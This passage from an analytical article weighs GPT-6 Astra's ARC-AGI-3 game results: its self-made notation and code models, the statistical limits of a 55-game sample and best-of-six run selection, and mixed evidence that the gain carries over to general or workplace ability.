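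Astra's notes are some evidence that it works out rules. It wrote down objects, coordinates and planned moves in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a separate experiment where it could run code, it wrote software for a maze with guards, including a program that compared the software's predictions with what happened. Testers could run that software on new levels and see where its predictions failed. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed Astra's use of such explicit models of its surroundings but called their robustness the key unanswered question.

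### How much 55 games can show

The fourth premise is about the failure rate, and 55 games is a small sample for estimating it. If the games were independent draws from one source, finishing all 55 would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a policy fails to finish at most 5.3 per cent of such games. Each game has at least six levels, but counting levels as separate draws would make the limit look much tighter than it is, because levels of the same game share their mechanics.

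GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent was also the best of six runs with the adapter, one at each setting for reasoning effort. Correcting for the choice of the best run raises the limit to 8.3 per cent. The choice made little difference to the score, since the worst run reached 96.7 per cent. TNW reports that OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6 per cent in draft and 99.99 per cent when published. The draft figure matches the run with maximum effort.

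Reducing the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 new games without a failure. Running them would cost roughly $100,000 at the price of Astra's best run, but making them would be harder. The foundation tested 414 candidates on people to get its 135 games. The limit would apply only to games that this studio designs and that pass its tests.

### From puzzle games to other work

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Its reason was that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, which comes close to rejecting the fifth premise.

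Results on other tests give the fifth premise only mixed support. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on an index of many benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Between the same two generations, the standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. Astra improved at long knowledge-work tasks and gave fewer false answers, but it got worse at some other tasks, including a banking support test. If the gain on ARC-AGI-3 reflected a large improvement in general ability, we would expect the index score to have risen too. However, an index can miss a real improvement if few of its tests involve exploring something unfamiliar.

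Epoch AI's tests of practical work support the same conclusion, since GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of the standard for employees on every task despite its perfect score on the games. The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and should require players to come up with new ideas, according to Faisal, so it may show whether the skill extends to invention. A company that wants to know whether a model can learn to use its internal software would need to test it directly on tasks from that software, with the harness it intends to use and people who can judge the results.
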